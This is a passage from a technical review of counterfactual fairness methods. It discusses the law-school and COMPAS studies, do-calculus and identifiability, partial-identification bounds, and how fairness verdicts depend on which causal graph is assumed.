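The symbol ~ means that the variable on its left follows the distribution on its right. N(m, s) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and a Poisson distribution covers the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The other letters are weights that the researchers estimated from the data with Stan, a program for fitting probabilistic models. A predictor called Fair K then forecasts the first-year average from the inferred K alone. Two scores are not enough to determine K exactly, so the problem with averaging applies to Fair K.

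For Level 3, they dropped K and gave each score its own error:

GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + ε₁

LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + ε₂

FYA = b₃ + r₃R + s₃S + ε₃.

The errors must be independent of race and sex but may be correlated with one another, as they would be if knowledge raised all three scores. To estimate ε₁ and ε₂, the researchers predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex and subtracted the predictions from the actual scores. If an applicant's predicted GPA is 3.1 and the actual GPA is 3.4, the residual is 0.3. A predictor called Fair Add forecasts the first-year average from the two residuals, so it compares applicants with others of the same race and sex.

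The comparison included two unfair baselines. The table gives each predictor's root mean squared error (RMSE) on the test students, a measure of typical error in the units of the first-year average.

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

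Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than Full's, and Fair K's about 6% higher. The order is what one would expect, since Fair Add rests on stronger assumptions and keeps more information. (The paper describes all four as logistic regressions, which is odd for a numerical outcome.)

We can't tell from the reported errors how much predictive power Fair K and Fair Add retain, because the study gives no error for assigning everyone the average grade. Silva notes that the law-school data have a relatively low signal-to-noise ratio, so even the best predictor leaves most of the variation in grades unexplained. A small rise in error can therefore remove much of a predictor's advantage over guessing the average.

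### Were the baselines unfair?

Kusner and colleagues also wanted to show that Full and Unaware violate the criterion. Nobody can observe a student's grades under another race, so they assumed the Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate those grades. They fitted the model's weights to the real data, then generated one set of students with their actual race and sex and another with race or sex changed. They fitted the baseline predictors to both sets and plotted the distribution of predicted grades for each. If a predictor met the criterion, the two curves would coincide.

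When race changed, Full's curves separated clearly, and so did Unaware's, though by less. When sex changed, both predictors' curves stayed nearly the same. The fitted model adds 0.93 to a man's expected GPA and 1.06 to a woman's, and the weight for the LSAT is 1.1 for both, so changing a student's sex in the model barely changes the scores that go into the predictors. The baselines therefore seem fair with respect to sex, but they might not in data where sex had a larger effect on these scores.

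Comparing curves is a looser test than Definition 5, which concerns individuals. Two curves can coincide even when half the students gain and half lose, which is why Kusner and colleagues reject average effects as a fairness criterion. The risk is small here because, in the model, changing sex moves every student's expected GPA in the same direction.

Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, fitted a different causal model to the law-school data, with race divided into white and non-white. Under that model, changing an individual student's race changed an ordinary linear predictor's forecast of the first-year average by a mean of 0.72, almost as much as the predictor's typical error of 0.87.

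All these results assume that the fitted causal model is true. If race affected the scores in some other way, the simulated students would be wrong, and so would the conclusions about the baselines. The simulation was not an independent test of the two fair predictors, because their fairness follows from the same assumptions.

In the supplement, Kusner and colleagues anticipate and reject the criticism that their approach is bound to do well under a model that obeys its assumptions. They argue that researchers in causal inference usually assess an algorithm by simulation, assuming that the true model belongs to the family the algorithm covers, to find out how the algorithm performs with limited data. Checking the causal model is a separate step with its own large literature, and they leave robustness to later work on approximate versions of the criterion.

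This is a good defence of a kind of experiment that the paper mostly lacks. One could generate students with a known K, run FairLearning on samples of different sizes, and measure how well it recovers K and how much its predictions change with race. The law-school study instead uses a single sample and applies the simulation only to the baselines. It shows that the method can be run on real data and that the baselines are unfair if the model is right, but not that they are unfair to actual law students.

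Relying entirely on others to check the model is also unsafe. The Level 2 equation gives the first-year average a standard deviation of 1 even among students with the same knowledge, race and sex. Assuming the same units throughout, no predictor could then have an RMSE much below 1, yet all four have errors below 0.93. A routine check would have found this mistake, though it may not matter much for fairness.

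### Police stops in New York

In a second illustration, in the supplement, Kusner and colleagues set out to estimate the effect of race on arrests from the New York Police Department's records of 38,609 stops of men in 2014. Their model uses a man's race and a single hidden factor, labelled "Criminality", to explain whether officers frisked, searched, used force on or arrested him. The factor is meant to represent other things about the man that influenced the police, and the model makes it independent of race. They claim no "solid theoretical basis" for the model and offer it only to illustrate the method.

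Police arrested 5,659 of the men. According to the model, they would have arrested 3,722 if all the men had been White and 6,439 if all had been Black Hispanic. Both totals look too low under the model's own assumptions. If the hidden factor is independent of race, the arrest rate with everyone White should equal the rate among the White men whom police actually stopped. That rate was 12.1%, which implies about 4,700 arrests. The rate among Black Hispanic men was 19.8%, which implies about 7,600 arrests if everyone had been Black Hispanic. Either the model fits the data poorly or there was an error in converting its probabilities into a count of arrests.

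The independence assumption is doubtful. The records cover only men whom officers chose to stop, and if officers stop members of one group on weaker grounds, the men they stop will differ between groups in the characteristics the hidden factor represents.

### Averaging predictions across groups

Later methods take the causal model as given and try to lose less accuracy. The simplest comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. They start with an ordinary, possibly unfair predictor φ(x, a), work out what the person's features would have been in the other group, and average the two predictions:

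Ŷ = P(A = a) φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) φ(x_{A←a′}, a′).

The weights are the groups' shares of the population, so they don't depend on which group the person belongs to. The formula therefore averages the same two numbers with the same weights in the actual and counterfactual worlds, and the result is fair for any φ as long as the counterfactual features are correct.

In the earlier policing example, the unfair regression predicted 10 for one resident but would have predicted 8 had the resident belonged to the other group. The groups are equally large, so the fair prediction is the simple average of the two, 9. The best predictor that uses only U also gives 9.

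That agreement is expected in theory. Zhou and colleagues assumed that U is independent of A and that x and a together determine U. They proved that if φ is the most accurate unfair predictor, the average is then the most accurate fair one. Under these assumptions, the average equals the expected value of Y given U, which FairLearning is also designed to estimate. With unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor, the two methods would therefore give the same predictions. Averaging can do better only if it is easier to learn or if the assumptions fail.

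Guldogan and colleagues compared the methods using linear predictors. They also tried averaging the actual and counterfactual features before making a single prediction. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Predictor | Law school data | Artificial data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair, using X and A | 0.758 | 0.377 |
| Fair, using U only | 0.829 | 1.112 |
| Fair, averaging features | 0.827 | 0.832 |
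| Fair, averaging predictions | 0.828 | 0.826 |

On the artificial data, averaging predictions reduced the error by about a quarter compared with using U alone. On the law-school data it made no real difference, since the errors varied by about 0.007 between random splits of the data. This may be because the artificial data come from nonlinear equations. A linear function of U cannot follow a curve, but X may already contain some of the curvature. The causal model for the law-school data is linear, so averaging has no such advantage there. Averaging did worse in an artificial task with ten possible outcomes, where it was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 58.9% for U alone.

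In practice the counterfactual features are estimates. Zhou and colleagues proved that if the estimates are off by at most ε, and φ changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, then the average gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions is at most Lε. With L = 3 and ε = 0.1, for example, the gap is at most 0.3. In their simulations, averaging was both the fairest and the most accurate method when the errors were purely random. When the error was a constant bias, averaging was still the most accurate, but the predictions of the two other fair methods changed less when A changed. With more random error added to the bias, averaging became the better method on both measures.

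φ may also perform badly on estimated features unlike any in its training data, so they proposed adding a copy of each training row with the counterfactual features and the other group's label, but with the original outcome. On simulated law-school data with gender as the protected attribute, predictors trained this way were more accurate and fairer than the two other fair methods, although an ordinary unfair predictor could still achieve a lower error. In this test too, the counterfactuals treated as true came from a generative model that the researchers had fitted to the real data.

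### Keeping a student's rank

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* offers a different improvement for Level 2 models. Fair K gives students with the same inferred knowledge the same prediction and discards all other information in their scores. The newer method keeps some of that information. It takes an existing predictor and ranks each student's prediction among those for students of the same group and roughly the same knowledge. It then replaces the prediction with the average of the predictions at that rank across all groups.

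Suppose, among students with the same level of knowledge, the existing predictor gives 0.6 to someone at the 80th percentile of one group and 0.2 to someone at the 80th percentile of the other. If the groups are the same size, both students now receive the average, 0.4. A student at the 50th percentile with the same knowledge will generally receive less, whereas Fair K would give all three the same prediction. The method needs no retraining or outcome data, but it needs enough students from each group at every level of knowledge.

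In a test on Black and White students from the law-school survey, Fair K's error was 8.6% higher than the unfair predictor's, and the new method's was 5.4% higher. The new method thus recovered more than a third of the accuracy Fair K lost, but it left slightly more unfairness, at 0.9% of the unfair predictor's level compared with 0.15% for Fair K. Unfairness here means the distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions among students with the same inferred knowledge.

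Those figures use knowledge inferred as in the 2017 study. The researchers repeated the test using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns hidden variables from data, to infer knowledge instead. The extra error then fell to 0.3% for Fair K and 0.2% for the new method, while 40% and 20% of the unfairness remained, respectively. Changing how knowledge was inferred affected both accuracy and measured fairness far more than changing the training method did. The fairness measure also relies on the inferred knowledge, so it cannot be used to check whether either version of that knowledge is still contaminated by race.

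## What do-calculus and data can settle

The predictors described so far are only as good as the causal model behind them. A school usually starts with its records and some beliefs about which variables cause which, and these may not be enough to answer a causal question. Researchers call a causal quantity identifiable if all causal models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data give it the same value. An analyst can then calculate it without knowing the equations. The assumptions usually take the form of a causal graph. Given a graph, observed data often determine the effect of an intervention but rarely determine the counterfactuals in Definition 5, even when combined with experimental data.

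### The three rules

Do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994), is a set of three rules for removing do(·) from an expression. An analyst starts with a quantity such as P(y | do(x)) and rewrites it until only ordinary probabilities remain, which can be estimated from the records.

Each rule applies only if certain variables are separated in the causal graph. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables can block a path in two ways:

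- The set contains a variable on the path where the arrows do not meet head to head, such as a common cause.
- Two arrows meet head to head at some variable, as in talent → admission ← wealth, and the set contains neither that variable nor any of its descendants. (Looking only at admitted students would unblock this path, because an admitted student without much talent probably had money.)

A set of variables separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them. Those two are then independent given the values in the set.

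In the rules, Y stands for the variables whose probabilities we want, S for variables that someone has already set, Z for the variables the rule applies to, and W for other observed variables. S and W can be empty.

1. **Dropping an observation.** P(y | do(s), z, w) = P(y | do(s), w) if S and W together separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into S.
2. **Treating an action as an observation.** P(y | do(s), do(z), w) = P(y | do(s), z, w) if S and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into S and the arrows out of Z.
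3. **Dropping an action.** P(y | do(s), do(z), w) = P(y | do(s), w) if S and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into S and the arrows into Z. However, a variable in Z keeps its incoming arrows if, once the arrows into S are gone, it still causes something in W.

The arrows into S disappear because setting S overrides its usual causes. In Rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z removes the effects of Z, so any remaining open path could make Z and Y correlated without Z causing Y. If S and W block all these paths, seeing Z = z and setting it to z give the same answer. Rule 3 applies when setting Z makes no difference to Y. Its exception matters because nobody sets Z on the right-hand side, so an effect of Z in W would give information about Z and therefore about its causes.

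### Adjusting for a confounder

In the earlier tutoring example, family wealth W affects both hours of tutoring X and the grade Y, and tutoring also affects the grade. To find the effect of setting the hours of tutoring, start with a step that uses only ordinary probability:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | do(x), w) P(w | do(x)).

Rule 3 simplifies the last term. Without the arrow into X, the only path between tutoring and wealth is X → Y ← W, and the arrows that meet at Y block it. Setting tutoring therefore does not change the distribution of wealth, so P(w | do(x)) = P(w).

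Rule 2 simplifies the other term. Without the arrow out of X, the only path between tutoring and the grade is X ← W → Y, and W blocks it. Among equally wealthy families it therefore makes no difference whether someone set the hours of tutoring or we merely observed them, so P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | x, w). The result is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) P(w).

This formula compares students within each level of wealth and then averages over the wealth of all students. The ordinary probability P(y | x) instead averages over the wealth of only the students who had that much tutoring. For one unit of tutoring, they give the same average grades as before, 1 and 1.5 respectively, but this time we calculated them from only the graph and the observed data.

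If the school had not recorded wealth, no such formula would exist for this graph. In other graphs the rules succeed despite a hidden common cause. Pearl gives the example of an unrecorded gene that affects both smoking, X, and lung cancer, Y. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, Z, and the gene does not affect tar directly, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′),

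which requires data only on smoking, tar and cancer. Two research teams proved in 2006 that the rules are complete for such effects, as Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, recounts. If no sequence of rules removes do(·), the graph and the observed data do not determine the answer. (The rules also extend to people who affect one another, but the causal graph must then cover several people at once.)

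### From interventions to individuals

If A shares no causes with the other variables, as with race and sex in the law-school models, Rule 2 gives P(ŷ | do(a)) = P(ŷ | a). The average effect of A on a prediction is then the difference between the groups' average predictions.

Definition 5 requires more than this because it involves two values of A. The person has A = a and features x, and we want the prediction under a′. An expression such as P(ŷ | do(a′), x) cannot represent the person's actual features, because everything in it describes the world after the intervention. It refers to people who would have features x under a′, who may be different people.

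Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with the equation X = A + U and the predictor Ŷ = λU, where λ is any number other than zero. The predictor is fair by Lemma 1, since changing A does not change U. Now consider people who share the same X. Those with A = a have U = x − a and those with A = a′ have U = x − a′, so

E[Ŷ | do(A = a), X = x] − E[Ŷ | do(A = a′), X = x] = λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a).

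As with the two earlier applicants who both scored 4, A has an effect among people with the same X, although nobody's own prediction depends on it. (The 2017 supplement gives this effect the opposite sign, which does not affect the argument.)

The comparison can also miss unfairness. The predictor Ŷ = X gives the same prediction to everyone with X = 4, so the comparison gives an effect of zero among them, even though each would have received a different prediction had they belonged to the other group.

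### Two models that no experiment can separate

The two earlier models show what this means for fairness: X = U and X = A XOR U, where U is a fair coin and XOR flips its value when A = 1. Suppose an experimenter assigns A at random and the predictor is Ŷ = X.

| | X = U | X = A XOR U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with X = 1 when A = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share with X = 1 when A = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Prediction for a person with A = 1 and X = 1 | 1 | 1 |
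| Prediction for the same person had A been 0 | 1 | 0 |
| People whose prediction depends on A | Nobody | Everybody |

No experiment on A can separate the models, so such experiments cannot be used to distinguish a fair predictor from one that is unfair to everybody. Setting X does not help either, because A remains random whatever value X takes.

If the designer cannot tell whether X = A XOR U or X = U, choosing a more cautious predictor does not solve the problem, because the only functions of A and X that are fair under both models are constants. The predictor A XOR X is fair under the first model, where it recovers U, but under the second it changes for everyone when A changes.

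The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of variables. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers m separate pairs of an input and an output, where each output either ignores its input or flips with it, as in the two coin models. This gives 2^m causal models, more than a million for 20 pairs, and all of them predict the same results for every experiment that sets variables to fixed values. Even with the results of all such experiments, determining the counterfactuals would take about m more bits of information for most of these models.

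One might suspect that this happens only with coins and XOR. Plečko and Bareinboim show otherwise in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). They proved that observed data and a complete causal graph do not determine the counterfactual effect in Definition 5 if A affects the outcome through other recorded variables, even if there are no hidden common causes. In their example, A is 1 for men, X is job performance and Y is salary:

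X = −A + U_X, Y = A + X + U_Y,

where U_X and U_Y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. A man performs one unit worse than he would have as a woman and gets one unit of extra pay, so his salary is the same either way. Now replace U_X with −U_X in the equation for men. The data and the graph stay the same, because U_X is symmetric around zero. But a man whose performance is −2 now has U_X = 1, and as a woman he would have had a performance of 1 and earned two units more.

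Plečko and Bareinboim also specify which averages data can determine. Under their assumptions about the graph, these include the average effect of A within a group, and within a subgroup defined by characteristics that A does not cause. For example, a law school could estimate the average effect of race on admission for applicants of a given age, but not for applicants with a given LSAT score if race affects the score. The second estimate requires knowing how applicants' scores under their actual race relate to the scores they would have had under another, and only the actual scores can be observed.

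They conclude that Kusner and colleagues' approach needs assumptions "orders of magnitude stronger" than a causal graph. This is a serious objection to using Definition 5 to audit someone else's decisions, since an outsider seldom knows the equations. It also applies to the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors, which have to infer U, but not to Level 1, which has no usable features in the law-school data.

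### Why not settle for averages?

An obvious alternative is to require only that the average effect be zero:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)).

Experiments or do-calculus can often settle whether this holds. Kusner and colleagues reject it because strong discrimination against half the population could cancel out strong discrimination in favour of the other half. This happens in the XOR model, where changing A from 0 to 1 raises the prediction for everyone with U = 0 and lowers it for everyone with U = 1, and the average does not change. Kusner and colleagues argue that calling such perfect balancing unlikely in practice is itself "a counterfactual claim in disguise", so it is better to state the counterfactual assumptions openly.

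If A shares no causes with the other variables, a predictor that satisfies Definition 5 for everyone has the same average under both values of A. A difference between the averages therefore proves that the predictor is unfair to some people, but comparing averages cannot prove that it is fair to anyone.

### Putting bounds on unfairness

When the data do not determine a quantity, they may still limit it to a range. Finding that range is called partial identification. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes it as two optimisation problems, one minimising the quantity and the other maximising it over all causal models that fit the data and the assumptions.

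With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, a person's prediction can respond to A in only four ways, whatever the background variables are: yes for both values of A, no for both, yes only if A = 1, or yes only if A = 0. These are few enough to work through by hand. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) uses these four response functions to describe all the models that fit the same data.

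Suppose 60% of people with A = 1 and 50% of people with A = 0 get a yes, and A shares no causes with anything else. Let q be the percentage of people who would get a yes in both cases. Then 60 − q would get a yes only if A = 1, and 50 − q only if A = 0. That leaves q − 10 who would get a no in both cases. None of these can be negative, so q lies between 10 and 50. The percentage of people whose prediction depends on A is

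(60 − q) + (50 − q) = 110 − 2q,

which lies between 10 and 90. The data prove some unfairness but say little about how much. If both rates were 50%, the range would be 0 to 100%, and the two coin models are its endpoints. If the rates were 95% and 90%, it would be only 5% to 15%, because few people in either group get a no.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If belonging to the group with A = 1 never turns a yes into a no, then q = 50 and exactly 10% of predictions depend on A. Plečko and Bareinboim mention this kind of assumption, called monotonicity, as one way to identify such quantities. A weaker assumption, that at most 5% of people would get a yes only if A = 0, gives a range of 10% to 20%. An analyst can keep raising this limit to see when the bounds stop being informative, which is the form of sensitivity analysis that *The Fragility of Fairness* recommends.

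Wu, Zhang and Wu, in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (2019), bounded the counterfactual effect when data do not determine it, and used the bounds to train classifiers. In *PC-Fairness* (2019), they and Tong extended the approach to effects along chosen paths, using an optimiser to search over all distributions of response functions that match the data. Earlier researchers had derived the tightest bounds only for particular causal graphs, so in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021), Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim sought a method that works for any graph.

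### Bounds for a criminal risk score

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) built on this work to audit COMPAS, software that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Its method does not require the auditor to know the equations or assume they are linear.

1. A causal discovery algorithm looks for independences in the data and lists the causal graphs that could explain them.
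2. The auditor removes graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record affects someone's age.
3. For each remaining graph, a sampling program repeatedly draws complete causal models that fit the data. It alternates between drawing a hidden value for each person and redrawing the equations and the distribution of U.
4. The program calculates the counterfactual effect in each sampled model and reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results.

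The third step is possible because the program doesn't have to consider every kind of hidden variable. Rho and colleagues proved that a limited number of hidden values is enough to reproduce both the data and the counterfactual quantity. For example, with four yes-or-no variables, no hidden variable needs more than 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values. In their test on 50,000 simulated records, the intervals contained the true values of all three effects examined.

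For COMPAS, a score above 5 out of 10 counted as high. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a defendant's chance of a high score would have changed, given the charge and the number of prior offences.

| Change | Charge | Prior offences | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 to over 30 | Misdemeanour | More than 2 | 2.9 to 36.7 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | Felony | More than 2 | 1.2 to 25.4 |
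| Woman to man | Misdemeanour | 2 or fewer | 7.9 to 47.4 |
| Woman to man | Felony | 2 or fewer | −6.3 to 31.0 |
| Woman to man | Misdemeanour | More than 2 | −35.6 to 6.6 |
| Woman to man | Felony | More than 2 | −40.8 to −2.0 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, which suggests unfairness to those defendants, but the intervals are so wide that the size of the unfairness is very uncertain. For younger defendants with two or fewer prior offences, the sampling did not converge and gave no usable result. The results for age are surprising, because defendants over 30 actually received high scores about 20 percentage points less often than younger ones. Hidden common causes of age and the score could reconcile the two findings, but it is hard to think of anything that causes a person's age.

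These intervals are not guaranteed bounds, because they leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models. How often the program draws a model also depends partly on the prior probabilities its designers chose, and more data cannot correct a poor choice of priors for models that fit equally well. If the program in the coin example treated every share of affected people from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the interval would run from 2.5% to 97.5% however much data the program had. It would exclude both of the example's models, including the one in which the predictor is fair. Rho and colleagues note that an auditor can instead use the smallest and largest sampled values, which approximate the full range if the sample is large enough.

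The counterfactual effect of race on the COMPAS score was exactly zero, so COMPAS was fair by the 2017 definition. But African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than others. The effect is zero because the graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, so the method attributes the whole gap to common causes such as where people live. Rho and colleagues still consider the gap unfair, because an algorithm could infer where defendants live and use that against them. Their paper introduces the subject with a different graph, in which racial bias among judges affects defendants' criminal records and, through them, the score. With that graph, the effect would no longer be zero by assumption.

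## Choosing a causal model when several are plausible

The result of the COMPAS audit depended on the causal graph, and experts often disagree about which graph is right. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) imagine a university that selects students for an honours programme by predicting who will graduate on time. In their model, race affects whether students need a job, a job affects how many hours they study, and study hours and motivation determine whether they graduate.

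A critic might say that race also affects study hours directly. Adding this arrow would not change which recorded features a fair predictor may use, because study hours already descend from race through the job. But it would change the motivation the university infers from a student's study hours, and therefore the fair prediction. Another critic might accept every arrow but object to replacing the hours a student actually studied with counterfactual ones. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing this objection, which is about values, with disputes about arrows, which better data may help to settle.

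### How one arrow changes the permitted features

Suppose a lender treats disability as the protected attribute, A. The lender records whether people do heavy manual work, X₁, and how much they have saved, X₂. Disability and savings are correlated, but independent among people who do the same kind of work. The first three graphs in the table fit this pattern. The last column applies Lemma 1, under which a predictor may use any recorded feature that does not descend from A.

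| Causal graph | Possible story | Permitted features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A → X₁ → X₂ | Disability keeps people out of manual work, and work determines savings | Neither |
| A ← X₁ → X₂ | Manual work injures people and determines savings | Both |
| A ← X₁ ← X₂ | People without savings take manual work, which injures them | Both |
| A ← X₁ → X₂ and A → X₂ | Manual work injures people and determines savings, and disability is expensive | X₁ only |

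Reversing the arrow between disability and work gives the lender two usable features instead of none. Adding an arrow from disability to savings then removes one of them. The lender can tell from the data that this extra arrow is needed, because disability and savings would no longer be independent among people who do the same work. But once an arrow connects every pair of the three variables, the lender can't use independences in the data to determine the arrows' directions, because all six possible causal orders fit.

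Without strong assumptions about the equations, even a perfect causal discovery algorithm can return only a set of graphs that imply the same independences, called a Markov equivalence class. For the first three graphs, it would return A – X₁ – X₂, with no directions on the edges. Real algorithms can also give different results on the same data. Zanna and colleagues ran three of them on the same census records, and paths relevant to fairness could be visible, absent or unresolved, depending on the algorithm. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) warns that slight differences in causal structure can lead to significant disagreement about fairness.

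### Using only what the possible graphs agree on

A cautious lender could use only the features that are safe in every possible graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for finding them. The method starts with the set of graphs from a discovery algorithm and narrows it using any arrows the designer already knows. A feature is then a definite descendant of A if it descends from A in every remaining graph, a definite non-descendant if it does so in none, and a possible descendant if it does so in only some.

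The method does not need to list all the graphs. Suppose two possible causal paths lead from A to a feature, each starting through a different neighbour of A, and no arrow joins the two neighbours. If both neighbours caused A, their arrows would meet head to head at A and leave a recognisable pattern in the data. If that pattern is absent, A must cause at least one of them, so the feature is a definite descendant of A.

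Zuo and colleagues tested two predictors. Fair uses only the definite non-descendants, while FairRelax adds the possible descendants, which makes it more accurate but somewhat less fair. The table gives the results for 100 random graphs with ten variables each. Unfairness is the average change in a person's prediction when A changes. In the main test, the researchers derived the set of possible graphs from the true graph. In a second test, they learned the set from the data.

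| Predictor | Unfairness, correct set | RMSE, correct set | Unfairness, learned set | RMSE, learned set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.264 | 0.616 |
| Unaware | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.203 | 0.631 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.084 | 1.071 |
| Fair | 0.000 | 1.137 | 0.079 | 1.112 |

With the correct set of non-descendants, Fair is exactly fair, but its error is almost 80% higher than Unaware's. With a learned set, it is about two fifths as unfair as Unaware, because the algorithm sometimes mistakes a descendant for a non-descendant. FairRelax's unfairness more than tripled when the graphs were learned, although Zuo and colleagues say that learning them makes little difference to it.

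The method works best if nothing in the graph causes A, as one might assume for sex. In the lender example, this assumption leaves only A → X₁ → X₂. The first arrow must point away from A, and the second must then point away from X₁, since otherwise both would point into X₁. Zuo and colleagues proved that under this assumption no possible descendants remain, so the designer can choose the same features as someone who knows the whole graph.

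They applied this result to the mathematics grades of 395 school students, with sex as the protected attribute. The learned graph had four descendants of sex: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Compared with Unaware, leaving these out raised the error only from 3.48 to 3.51 and reduced measured unfairness from 0.25 to zero. The researchers generated the counterfactuals from the same learned graph, so the zero is not independent evidence.

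The method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias. It is also a Level 1 method, so it cannot help with the law-school data if race affects every score.

### Averaging over the possible graphs

Someone auditing an existing classifier can instead check how much the fairness verdict depends on the causal graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for doing this.

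1. Resample the training data many times and run a discovery algorithm on each sample, with any restrictions the auditor is willing to impose.
2. List every graph that is compatible with each result.
3. Fit equations to each graph and use them to compute what each person's features would have been with a different A.
4. Give these features to the classifier and report how many predictions switch, with an average and a 95% interval across the graphs.

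The procedure also scores how much the graphs differ. The score is 0 if every arrow is always present or always absent, and 1 if every arrow appears half the time.

The test used simulated data with a protected attribute A and two features. The table shows the results for a logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. The switch rate is the percentage of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one if A had been 1 instead of 0.

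| Restriction on the graphs | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| Neither feature causes A | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| A does not directly cause X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| A does not directly cause X₂ | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

The 20.5% average in the first row is misleading because it describes hardly any of the graphs. The 100 samples produced 327 graphs, the number that would result if 91 samples gave the chain A – X₁ – X₂, with three graphs each, and nine gave a graph with all three variables joined, with six each. A comes first in 109 of the 327 graphs, and in those more than half of the negative predictions switch. In most of the others, almost none do. The average also depends on counting each graph equally.

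The restriction in the third row is more dangerous. The simulation drew A at random, so nothing caused it, and the restriction in the second row is true. Forbidding an arrow from A to X₁ forces the algorithm to explain their correlation with causation in the wrong direction. This produces a narrow interval around the wrong answer, so a narrow interval does not show that the restrictions used to obtain it are correct.

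Valério and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, leaving race out of the inputs. They assumed that none of the other recorded variables causes race. Of the white defendants whom the classifiers predicted would not reoffend, between 26.5% and 42.2% would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black, depending on the classifier. One interval ran from 28.8% to 28.8%. The earlier COMPAS audit gave much wider intervals, but it allowed for hidden variables and many forms of equation. Valério and colleagues assumed linear equations and no hidden variables, so their intervals reflect little besides uncertainty about which variables cause which.

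### Approximate fairness under several models

Russell and colleagues address a different task, training a predictor that people with competing causal models could all accept. They considered averaging the fair predictors from the different models, weighted by each model's probability. They rejected this because the averaged prediction could be quite unfair to someone under one or even all of the models, and because regulators might require a limit on the worst case.

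Exact fairness under every plausible model is usually too strict a requirement. Suppose the average score X is two points higher in the group with A = 1. One expert believes A causes the whole difference, so X = 2A + U. Another believes A causes one point and a hidden common cause of A and X accounts for the other, so X = A + U, with U one point higher on average in that group. Both models fit the data. For a linear predictor Ŷ = wX + vA, changing A from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by 2w + v under the first model and by w + v under the second. Both changes are zero only if w and v are zero, which makes the predictor constant.

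Russell and colleagues therefore allow small changes. A predictor f satisfies (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness under a causal model if

P(|f(X_{A←a}, a) − f(X_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

for every x, a and a′. Here ε is the largest change that the designer tolerates, and δ is the greatest permitted probability of exceeding it. If the model determines the counterfactual features exactly, δ is set to 0. In the two experts' example, with ε = 0.5, the designer can use Ŷ = X − 1.5A. The prediction then rises by 0.5 according to one expert and falls by 0.5 according to the other. No linear predictor with a larger weight on X would satisfy both.

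To find such a predictor, the algorithm first fits every causal model and generates each person's counterfactual features under each one. It then chooses f to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{a′≠aᵢ} μⱼ(i, a′).

The first term is the average prediction error over n people. The second adds up the penalties over all the models j, where

μⱼ(i, a′) = max{0, |f(xᵢ, aᵢ) − f(xᵢⱼ, a′)| − ε}

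and xᵢⱼ stands for person i's counterfactual features under model j. Changes smaller than ε cost nothing. If a model leaves the counterfactual uncertain, the penalty is an average over random draws. The designer tries different values of λ and keeps the smallest one that achieves the required fairness. The finished predictor needs only a person's recorded data, so nobody has to infer U when making a decision.

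The researchers tried this on Black and white students in the law-school survey, with the Level 2 and Level 3 models from the 2017 study as the competing causal models. As they reduced ε, the error rose from near that of an unfair predictor towards that of a constant predictor. They also predicted reoffending from the COMPAS records, using two models that disagree about whether the charge and criminal record directly affect the COMPAS score. Even with a small δ, their classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and their accuracy approached that of the unfair classifiers as ε increased.

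The guarantee covers only the models on the list. It was also weaker in these tests than the definition suggests. Russell and colleagues required the condition to hold for only 95% of the people in the data, and they used values of δ as high as 0.5, which would let a person's prediction change by more than ε half the time.

### Testing for hidden common causes

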